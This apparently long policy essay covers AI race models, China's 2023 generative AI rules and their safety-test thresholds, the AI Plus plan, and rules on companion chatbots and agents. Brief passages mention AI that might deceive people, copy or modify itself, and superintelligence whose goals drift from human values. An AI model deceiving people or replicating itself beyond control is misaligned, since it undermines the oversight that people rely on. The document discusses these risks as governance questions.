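Halving enmity reduces the danger in every row and removes it completely when there are two ignorant teams. More surprisingly, ignorance is safest, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble on fewer precautions. When everyone knows everything, the leading team takes precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second, so a close race is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them, sharing discoveries, and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

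The percentages are not forecasts. The model covers a single race and a single decision, and the teams cannot watch each other and react. In the model, safety always slows a team down, so the results cannot show that Ding was wrong to doubt this. They do show that if safety slows teams down, fear of crashing will not be enough to make rivals careful.

Some philosophers reject the description of this rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, because people overestimate the prize and because one state's race makes its opponents more likely to race too. If so, governments need to correct a mistaken view of their interests more than they need to escape a prisoner's dilemma.

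### What later models add

Some models are closer to the ordinary driving Ding had in mind, because teams do business for many rounds before the race ends. In *To regulate or not* (2019), each team decides every round whether to follow safety procedures, which cost money and time, or to ignore them and move faster at a greater risk of a setback to itself. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the possibility that customers find out when a team ignores safety. Teams share each round's market in proportion to their speed, but a team that is caught sells nothing in that round.

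This is close to Ding's first premise, and it gives a threshold for how likely discovery must be to deter cutting corners. Suppose cutting corners makes a team one and a half times as fast as its careful rival, so that it gets 60% of the market instead of half. Leaving aside the final prize and the cost of precautions, cutting corners is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in six, since 60% × 5/6 is half. Ding's argument is therefore stronger where customers and regulators can see what companies are doing, though a large final prize weakens it.

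People may not make this calculation, however. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of participants play such a race. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised that player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum was 90%, and the difference between the 60% and 90% groups was not significant. The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of a player's choice, with unsafe choices much more likely after the opponent had made one. Falling behind also seemed to matter, though the statistical support for that was weaker. These findings came from exploratory analysis after the two planned hypotheses had failed, and the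 participants were 338 volunteers, not AI companies. Still, many players chose the unsafe option even though the risk fell entirely on them, which is the most favourable case for Ding's comparison.

Theorists disagree about whether a shared catastrophe restrains rivals. Normally, the more harm a mistake would do, the more a company gains by waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this reasoning fails in a race to artificial general intelligence. Each rival compares moving first with moving second. If the catastrophe would hurt it equally in both cases, the loss cancels out of the comparison, however large it is.

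*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a less gloomy result by assuming that the rivals can watch each other. Its two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower pace. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the leading firm moves ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the risk is low, but hold back without any government telling them to if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself.

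In the simplest version, where the risk is constant once the leader is ahead of safety, the two firms gain from holding back only if the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the profit growth they give up. If profits would grow by 10% a year at full speed and safety advances half as fast, holding back means giving up five points of growth, which is worthwhile only if racing carries a risk above about 5% a year. A firm that breaks away alone has more to gain, because it also takes business from its rival. Hidden progress increases that gain by giving the firm time to build a lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues had found ignorance safest, but their teams decide only once, whereas firms that can respond to each other's moves need to see them.

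People may also drive faster when they have better brakes. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe call this risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states. When states are holding back from the riskiest versions of a technology, making those versions safer can persuade the states to deploy them, and this can cancel or reverse the gain in safety. Ding's comparison has the same implication, since his driver wants a working brake in order to accelerate. Whether there are also fewer crashes depends on how much faster the driver goes.

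### Shared rules, liability and cheaper safeguards

When a rule binds every competitor, a company can be careful without falling behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference this makes. In its scenario, three companies are approaching AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. If they race, they reach it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all limit the computing power they devote to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down less than they would under a common limit, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

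Gan took the 75% input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the absolute numbers deserve little trust, but the comparison between policies is more useful. Making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%. In this model, safety work, the equivalent of brakes, reduces the risk, but a speed limit reduces it far more. Gan makes the same criticism of an accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for audits of their safety but not their pace.

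Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Actual open-source releases come late and leave much out, so the finding supports China's open-source policy less than it might seem to.

No authority above states can impose a rule on them, so any agreement has to be worth keeping. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a bargain in which the lagging country gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) proposes that the winner share its gains, which makes losing less bitter and cutting corners less tempting. Ding's appeal to the United Nations belongs with these ideas. But Beijing dismissed the September 2026 calls for a slowdown, including the worldwide one that Dario Amodei, the head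 of Anthropic, wanted China to join. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia says that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and will not accept a pause shaped by American companies. That position is consistent with wanting rules that China helps to write, but it also means that the shared rule does not yet exist.

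Liability deals with the harm to outsiders. If the company in the invented example had to compensate injured bystanders, it would have its own reason to worry about a 47% chance of an accident, and it might decide to test even if that took six months. Drug companies already face something like this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes their caution to strict approval before sale, together with liability, insurance and customers who prefer proven medicines, and finds most of these missing in AI. Filling the gap is harder for AI than for drugs. Yao Xu of Fudan University, who heads a Shanghai centre on AI governance, points out in the interview *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) that no country makes the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which others build, bear unlimited liability for what happens later.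 Yao explains that anyone can download an open model and change it, which makes it difficult to trace harm back to the developer. Damages also can't cover a catastrophe larger than the company, which would go bankrupt long before it had paid.

The reply closest to Ding's own thinking is to make safeguards faster. If researchers could do the three-month test in one month with the same results, launching after the test would give an expected 10.0 months of service over the year. Over six months it would give 4.8, slightly more than the 4.7 from launching at once, so safety and deployment would no longer conflict even for the impatient company. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's slogan for this aim is the "AI-45° Law", named after the diagonal of a graph on which safety and performance rise together. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development*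 (2025) describes students there attacking language models to find their weaknesses. Nothing forces safety and performance to rise together, however, so the word "law" is optimistic. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain but, in their standard case, never completely rules out a race.

### Yao Xu on building safeguards in

In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, Yao (2025) proposes "full-cycle" governance, in which developers consider security from the earliest research and design, regulators adjust their oversight of deployed systems to how they are used, and monitoring and emergency plans cover operation. In the interview, Yao rejects the idea that development and regulation are opposites, arguing that companies can learn from clear rules what they must not do and what is worth doing, which reduces uncertainty and makes innovation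 more efficient.

This is a better argument than the brake image because it concerns a problem that safeguards can remove. A company that does not know what the regulator will demand may delay a product or build it twice. But the argument depends on clear rules, and Yao doubts that lawmakers can write them quickly enough. AI changes so fast that a comprehensive law might be out of date when it took effect, so Yao prefers frequent small revisions. Each revision brings back some of the uncertainty, and an engineer who wants to build in safeguards from the start has to guess next year's rules. Yao offers no figures on whether early safeguards save more than they cost.

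Yao does not deny the costs. The interview mentions companies' "internal trade-offs between compliance costs and commercial interests". Yao's later article, *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (2026), warns equally against piling up restrictions and against leaving governance until after problems arise. Like Xi's formula, this advice is little help to an official who can avoid only one of the two mistakes.

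### Zeng Yi on superintelligence

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, openly accepts a trade-off between development and safety in one case. In June 2023 his position was close to Ding's. He wrote in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* that controlling the risks of AI was meant to keep development steady rather than hinder it. He said the same of an open letter he had signed calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. He also thought the dangers of existing AI were more pressing than those of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect.

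By February 2026 Zeng was arguing instead that it is better to "slow down a bit" on superintelligence than to risk something irreversible. In an interview with a People's Daily commentator, published in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he separates two kinds of problem. Developers can deal with privacy leaks and disinformation by attacking a model, repairing it and testing it again. Ding's comparison with driving fits these problems, because developers can learn from a failure. Zeng considers superintelligence different because a small mismatch between its goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe. He expects the main current method of teaching values to AI, in which people rate its answers, to stop working at that level. He therefore argues that developers should not lower their guardrails to protect a model's performance.

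The case depends on whether anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe. MIRI quotes Zeng telling a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that nobody has a practical way to keep it safe enough to avoid catastrophe. If he is right, the length of the test hardly matters, because there is no test the system could pass. The delay is harder to justify for someone who expects safety methods to arrive along with the systems, as they have for many other technologies. Zeng himself offers something far short of an engineering plan, the hope that a superintelligence might develop empathy and moral intuition by itself.

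His conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Chinese slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. It fits much better with the sentence from Ding, a member of the Standing Committee, which implies that a driver who knows nobody has yet built a brake for his car should not accelerate.

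## China's generative AI rules of 2023

China's leaders say that the state can pursue development and security together. The country's rules for generative AI are a good test of this because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published both a draft and a final version. The CAC released a strict draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and accepted comments until 10 May. In July, the CAC and six other regulators issued a softer final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2023) reported. The measures took effect on 15 August.

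### What changed between April and July

The table compares the draft rules with the final text. The draft is from *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated into English by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023). The final text is from *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

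| Subject | April draft | July measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Outputs | Content must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public; research and internal use are exempt |
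| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Correcting banned content | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Stop it "promptly", correct the model and report to the authorities; no fixed deadline |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, suspension or closure, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension; no fine |

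The draft's accuracy rules mattered most. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called them "a potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots. A language model generates answers from patterns in a vast amount of text, much of it mistaken, so no developer can guarantee that every sentence is true. A company that followed the draft literally could not have launched a chatbot. The final measures require only an effort to make the output accurate.

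The change in scope may be smaller than it looks. The draft's Chinese wording can also mean that the rules cover only those who develop or use generative AI *in order to* serve the public, in which case pure research was never included. The July text removed the ambiguity. The state also gave up little by dropping the fine, since 100,000 yuan was about $14,000. Regulators kept the power to suspend a service, a much greater threat to a chatbot company, and could still impose fines under the data and privacy laws.

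Users lost some protections between the draft and the final text. The final text dropped a ban on companies building profiles of users from what they typed. It also requires measures against overreliance and addiction only for minors, where the draft had required them for all users.

Other changes made the rules stricter. Companies now had to report both illegal content and users who were breaking the law to the authorities. A new article provided for technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules. The list of banned content no longer included a vague item about upsetting "economic order or social order", but it now included harm to the nation's image and to social stability.

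The final text also says that the state places "equal emphasis on development and security". This principle was missing from the draft, so it entered the rules just as the CAC was loosening them. The CAC also added the science and technology progress law as a legal basis, which the law firm Han Kun (2023) saw as another sign of support for innovation. But the article that lists the legal bases also gained a reference to preserving national security. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* fairly summarizes the rules as still meant mainly for control.

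### Who asked for the changes

The lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) wrote that the regulators had "substantially revised" the measures in response to public feedback. The Japanese scholar Kawashima (川島, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, calls the revision an abrupt turn towards innovation. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, used public statements by companies and legal experts to infer what their formal comments probably contained.

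Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan gave a fuller account in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In their account, Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, and the final text adopted many of them. They also say that large technology companies, especially Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Baidu had an obvious motive, since it had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft. But the evidence for the lobbying is weaker than the evidence for the scholars' role. The only source they cite for it is a newspaper article from March 2023, before the draft was released.

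Singer and Sheehan point to China's circumstances at the time to explain why the CAC gave in. The release of ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind, and American export controls of October 2022 threatened their supply of advanced chips. The economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The companies' objections do not explain the decision, because companies object to strict rules in most countries.

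They find further evidence in the signatures. The NDRC, the economic planning ministry, signed second of seven bodies, after the CAC. In China, they write, the order of signatures is one measure of a ministry's influence. But the order here may be mostly protocol. Sheehan's earlier list of AI rules shows that the education, science, industry and police ministries signed a 2021 document in the same order as in 2023, and official lists normally place the NDRC before all of them. The fact that the NDRC signed at all is stronger evidence, because it had signed none of the earlier AI regulations on that list. Its signature suggests that somebody in the government wanted the economic planners to have a say, though it does not show which clauses they changed.

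### What a company must test before launch

The Interim Measures did not explain how a company could prove that its chatbot was acceptable. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, did so in February 2024, in a document translated as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The national standard that followed in 2025 has the same main thresholds. The company can run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, in these steps:

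1. It samples each source of training data and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, of which 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the collection, with a threshold of 98%.
2. It writes a bank of test questions, ideally 2,000 or more, covering all 31 risks in the standard. It draws at least 1,000 of them for human reviewers, and does the same for a keyword filter and for a classifier, a program trained to recognise banned content. By each method, at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of the 31 risks.
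3. It draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.
4. At least three responsible managers sign the report, which the company submits when it files the service with the regulator. One person may sign in two roles.

The 90% threshold applies to all the risks together, which makes it weak for some of them. The bank of 2,000 questions has to include only 20 on grossly inaccurate content in services such as medical information, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. A model could get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point. The 17 political and discrimination risks account for at least 850 of the 2,000 questions, and the refusal test also covers them.

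The 2024 document also told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and about the use of AI to write malware or create biological weapons, but it included no tests for these risks. The 2025 standard omits the general chapter that contained this warning.

Companies subject to the rules, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu, helped to write the tests in the 2024 document. Involving them is useful because their engineers know what they can measure, but it also gives them a chance to set thresholds that they can already meet. Singer and Sheehan think that the standards gave developers a clearer, though still burdensome, route to compliance. CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the 2025 version can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. As well as using companies' own reports, the CAC's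 specialist teams have audited models, concentrating on politically sensitive questions.

### "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security"

On 14 July 2023, the day after the CAC published the measures, the business magazine Caijing ran an analysis by Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law. Its title ended 不发展是最大的不安全, which Singer and Sheehan translate as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". They note that party circles often use the phrase. A more literal translation is "not developing is the greatest *un-anquan*".

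The phrase treats development as part of security, as the legal definition of state security already does. On this view, a rule that slows Chinese companies creates one danger while reducing another, so loosening it can count as a security measure. This argument was probably useful in 2023 because people could ask the CAC for softer rules without seeming to care less about security.

The slogan goes further than Xi's formula, which directs officials to pursue both development and safety, because the word "greatest" makes neglecting development the worse mistake. Taken literally, the slogan would justify removing almost any safeguard that slowed a company down. Zhang evidently did not take it that far, since she is named among the main drafters of both the 2024 tests and the 2025 standard.

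Like Xi's warning about falling behind, the slogan does not cover harms that a stronger AI industry would not prevent, such as a chatbot giving a patient false medical advice. The argument should also weaken as China catches up, because falling behind becomes less likely while more powerful models can do more harm.

### Four eras of policy

Singer and Sheehan place the 2023 rules in a longer cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. The state of the economy has a similar effect, since a growing economy can better withstand strict rules.

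| Era | Leaders' view of Chinese technology | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and little regulation |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some fields | 2.3% growth in 2020, then 8.4% in 2021 | Penalties for technology companies; rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
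| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Weak | Softer generative AI rules; delay of a general AI law |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Unsettled |

The July measures fit this account well, but the April draft does not. By April, ChatGPT had been out for months and the economy was already in trouble, so on this account the CAC should have been loosening its rules. Singer and Sheehan explain that regulators at first followed their established approach, which is plausible because the CAC had finished its deepfake rules only days before ChatGPT appeared. But that means the cycle describes the leadership better than it describes the ministries, which have their own habits and mandates.

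The cycle's two possible causes, confidence and economic growth, are also hard to separate. Singer and Sheehan say that the two moved together until 2025, so the first three eras cannot show which mattered more. The start of the crackdown does not fit the economic explanation well. The authorities stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, in November 2020, a year of only 2.3% growth. The strong figure for 2021 came later, although officials may already have expected a recovery.

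DeepSeek's success made it easier to separate the effects of confidence and economic growth on AI regulation, because China now had strong models and a weak economy. Singer and Sheehan declined to predict which would matter more, but saw early signs of tighter control. Events since July 2025 mostly support their observation. The legislature added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law that October, according to *人工智能月刊*, a monthly from the law firm Merits & Tree (2025). In July 2026, rules on human-like chatbots took effect, and the CAC announced that one campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 noncompliant AI products (Merits & Tree, 2026). This suggests that confidence matters more than growth, though one episode cannot settle the question.

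The same period also produced the AI Plus programme. The cycle treats control and growth as alternatives, so it does not easily explain a period in which the state increased both. The ministries have not kept to their expected roles either. In July 2026 the NDRC, whose rise Singer and Sheehan associate with looser rules, promised to speed up work on the delayed AI law. A report covered in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) described the new approach as practical use combined with comprehensive regulation, which is close to Xi's formula.

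### What the registrations count

Officials can point to the number of approved services as evidence that the rules have not held the industry back. A company must file a public generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if the service can influence public opinion. Companies completed 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024, by Singer and Sheehan's count. Another 446 in 2025 brought the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest total, from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, including 133 added in September and October. A further 955 apps and functions that run on filed models had completed a simpler local registration.

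These numbers show that many companies can comply with the rules, but not that the rules left innovation unharmed, because the registry does not record whether companies abandoned, delayed or dulled services in order to pass. Filings would probably have risen under most rules, since models became better and cheaper everywhere in these years. Measuring the rules' effect would require an estimate of how many services would have appeared without them, or under the April draft, and nobody has one.

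The number of completed filings also depends on how fast officials work. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants and cut the average filing time to two months. Faster processing raises the first-year count even if companies build nothing new. Two months is still a real delay in an industry that replaces its models so often.

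Filings are also a poor measure of the industry's size. China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026), many times the number of services ever filed. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, while filings were rising. Singer and Sheehan blame the fall on slow growth, regulatory scrutiny and geopolitical uncertainty. They conclude from the filings that the state had grown more confident of controlling what chatbots say.

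The exemption for internal use allows a better test of whether the rules did harm. If Chinese companies adopted AI much faster for their own staff than for the public, and the gap was smaller at companies elsewhere, the rules might explain some of the difference. The registry is not enough to make this comparison because it covers only services offered to the public.

### Whether the state traded control for growth

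Singer and Sheehan write that the leadership wanted to close the gap with American companies "even if it meant giving up some control", but this is too strong a description of the change to the accuracy rules. If nobody can obey a rule, the regulator must either ban the product or ignore the rule, and ignoring it protects no one. Replacing the rule with a duty to improve accuracy, and later with tests, helped companies and probably protected users better than an unenforced rule would have. In this case, the official claim that better rules can serve both development and safety holds up.

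Elsewhere the state did make concessions to growth. It dropped the ban on profiling, the three-month deadline and the assessment of every service offered to the public, which gave companies more freedom and users fewer guarantees. Most of what it dropped belonged to the part of *anquan* that a European regulator would call consumer protection.

The final rules weakened protections for the party's own security much less. They kept the political prohibitions and still required an assessment for the services most able to influence opinion. The state may also have found that chatbots threatened it less than it had feared. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan does less damage there than in a post shared by millions. If that was the reason, officials relaxed the rules because the danger looked smaller, and they gave up little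 control they still thought they needed.

The exemption for research and internal use matters more for some kinds of *anquan* than for others. It hardly weakens censorship, because the public never sees the output. Mimi Zou and Lu Zhang describe the measures as aimed at public-facing services, and particularly at the safety and security of their content. For someone worried about loss of control over AI, the exemption is a serious gap. A company can train a very capable model and use it internally, and these rules do not apply until it offers the model to the public.

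## The AI Plus plan and the safety rules issued beside it

Two years after the generative AI measures took effect, China's cabinet, the State Council, set out to put AI into almost every industry and public service. Its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), published on 26 August, is the main text of AI Plus and covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants AI to help breed crops, teach children, diagnose patients, check tenders for public contracts and keep old people company.

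The last of the plan's fourteen numbered items, on safety, calls for safeguards against opaque models, hallucinations (falsehoods that a model presents as fact) and biased algorithms. It also calls for the monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems that Xi had asked the Politburo for in April.

### Targets and rewards

The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents is supposed to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as booking travel or moving files, rather than only answering questions. The State Council did not say what the 70% is a percentage of, and interpretations differ. The South China Morning Post described the target as adoption of AI-powered devices across industries. Khodachek and Leksyutina (2026), in *Conflicting views*, an opinion article in China Daily, took it to mean about 70% penetration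 in "key domains of governance, production and everyday services". How hard the target is to reach depends on what is counted. China could reach 70% for phones with a built-in assistant just by waiting for people to replace their old phones, whereas getting 70% of companies to trust an agent with their payments would be a huge change.

Sheehan argues in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the vagueness hardly affects how such plans work. He calls them "call-and-response" policies, in which the leadership announces a priority and officials, companies and investors respond with whatever projects they can think of. Participating officials can expect better performance ratings and faster promotion. The NDRC coordinates the programme, while ministries and local governments write their own versions. Eight national agencies issued one for manufacturing in January 2026, and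 the term "artificial intelligence" appears more than 1,400 times in the provinces' new five-year plans, according to People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026).

The State Council issued the AI Plus plan without a formula for grading officials on AI. Climate policy has one. According to the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), provinces that miss a single main carbon target must propose corrections within 30 days, and the annual results become part of senior officials' performance reviews. Without a formula for AI, an ambitious mayor's best strategy is probably to pursue a visible project. A party campaign that began in February 2026 may weaken this incentive. Frank Chen of the South China Morning Post reported that analysts saw it as an attempt to turn local officials away from headline growth figures.

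In Chongqing, a city-province of about 32 million people, the *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) promises to pass 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national plan, and 80% by 2027. It also has the city count AI spending that qualifies as research as if it were profit when assessing its state-owned companies. A company that would have earned 100 million yuan, but spent 10 million of it on AI research, still gets credit for the full 100 million. This removes a reason not to invest, but the credit depends on the spending, not on whether the system works or is safe.

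Baotou, a steel and rare-earths city in Inner Mongolia, responded more cautiously. Baotou Municipal Government's *包头市“人工智能+”行动实施方案（2026—2028年）* (2026) sets no percentage and leaves subsidies for later. Its industrial sections go as far as naming the steps of steelmaking that AI should control, but its paragraph on safety is general. Most of that paragraph, including the lines on data leaks, privacy and secrets, matches Chongqing's of five months earlier almost word for word, though both cities may have copied from a common source. There is little sign in it that anyone had thought about what could go wrong with AI in Baotou. Neither city gives its safety tasks a number or a deadline.

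### How much people use AI, and how much they trust it

The best figures for 2026 come from the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reported that over 700 million people in China, slightly more than half the population, used generative AI by the end of June. The total is an estimate, according to the Chinese report by Wang (王, 2026), *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, but Xinhua's English report omits this. About 76% of users ask AI questions, 48% use it for images or video, and 33% use it for work summaries, minutes or slides, according to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026). The same article reports that over 30% of larger manufacturers use AI.

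None of these figures measures progress towards the 70% target, because people can ask a chatbot a question without a new device or an agent. The manufacturing figure is closer to the plan's purpose, but a factory with one AI camera on its inspection line may count the same as a factory that AI largely runs. MERICS suggests that productivity per worker is a better measure than the number of robots.

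Sheehan's doubts in September 2025 were about this deeper kind of use. Local governments had less money than during earlier technology campaigns, and private investment in Chinese AI companies had fallen from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Rebuilding a company's work around AI was also far harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app had been. He thought richer places such as Shanghai and Guangdong might still show others how to do it. The user numbers don't show whether companies are making this change, since hundreds of millions of people can use chatbots while most firms work as before.

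In surveys, people in China express far more confidence in AI than people in the West. In spring 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos polls online and warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole. The question does not mention trust, but the public relations firm Edelman asked about trust in late 2025 and found a similar gap. Among its Chinese respondents 87% trusted AI, compared with 32% of its American ones.

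High trust probably helps adoption, but it is poor evidence of safety, which still has to be checked by inspecting the systems themselves. People may trust AI because it has served them well, because the news they see is favourable, or because they have not heard about its failures. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a national priority.

### Which of the new rules bind

Regulators issued a good many safety documents while the government was promoting AI. They differ widely in legal force.

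| Document | Date | Main content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling measures | In force 1 September 2025 | AI-generated content needs a visible label where it could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's data | Binding; penalties come from other laws |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | A catalogue of risks and recommended precautions | Advice |
| Guidelines on AI models in government | 10 October 2025 | AI may assist officials; departments should test it and review its output | Advice to government departments |
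| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force 1 January 2026 | The state is to support AI research, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring | Binding law, but the AI clause sets no duties or fines for companies |
| Ethics review measures | 20 March 2026 | Organisations doing ethically risky AI work need an ethics committee; some projects also need outside experts | Binding |
| Opinions on AI agents | 8 May 2026 | Limits on what agents may decide; filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors | Policy guidance, with no penalties of its own |
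| Measures on human-like AI services | In force 15 July 2026 | Protections for users of AI companions | Binding; fines up to 200,000 yuan |

The documents that cover the broadest range of risks are the least binding. In *AI Governance Pursues Balanced Development and Security*, Jiang (2026) praises version 2.0 of the framework for balancing development and security. But the framework is only advisory, so a company that disagrees with the balance can ignore it.

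The rules on AI companions are the strictest of the group. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide for companies, sets out the duties. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They must remind heavy users every two hours how long they have been talking, and let people leave without coaxing them to stay. If a user appears suicidal, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It must also assess the service's safety before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Fines reach 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, only if a violation harms someone's life or health. As with the 2023 measures, the power to shut down a service is a more serious threat than the fines.

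The list of banned output still opens with national security and subversion. But most of the new duties protect lonely, young or elderly users, which is *anquan* in a sense that a European or American regulator would recognise. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as a significant move beyond content control towards wider social risks. According to an article in Just Security, an American law journal, the United States could learn from the draft.

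The companion rules are also the clearest case of the government promoting a product before restricting it. In August 2025 the State Council told officials to speed up the development of AI apps for "companionship", and praised AI's role in "providing emotional comfort". The CAC published draft restrictions four months later, on 27 December, and the final rules took effect the following July. The NDRC, which coordinates AI Plus, was one of the five agencies that issued them. The economic planners thus accepted limits on a product their own programme promotes, which supports the official claim that development and safety can advance together.

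The final text also limited the burden on industry. Carnegie had warned that the draft's effect would depend on whether it covered only companion chatbots or nearly all chatbots. The final version excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. It is unclear whether the rules cover a general-purpose chatbot that a lonely person confides in every night.

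### Agents without a test

The rules for agents are at an earlier stage. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, three agencies divide decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those an agent may make alone. Users keep the final say. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents and can require registration, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the agencies rely mostly on companies to assess themselves.

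This is a sensible division, since an agent that makes mistakes in a calendar does less harm than one that makes mistakes in approving loans. However, much of the text consists of instructions to "study" and "explore", and a system for evaluating whether agents are secure is among the things officials are to explore. China had therefore set a date for the wide use of agents before it had an agreed way to test them. The CAC repeated the 70% target when it introduced the guidance. Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

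### The general AI law

A general AI law could make some of this advice binding. But the State Council dropped the draft AI law from its legislative plan in 2025, as Zhang Linghan noted in a commentary translated by Geopolitechs. In March 2026 the legislature promised only further research, China Daily reported. In May, however, the State Council put faster work on "comprehensive AI legislation" on its agenda for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

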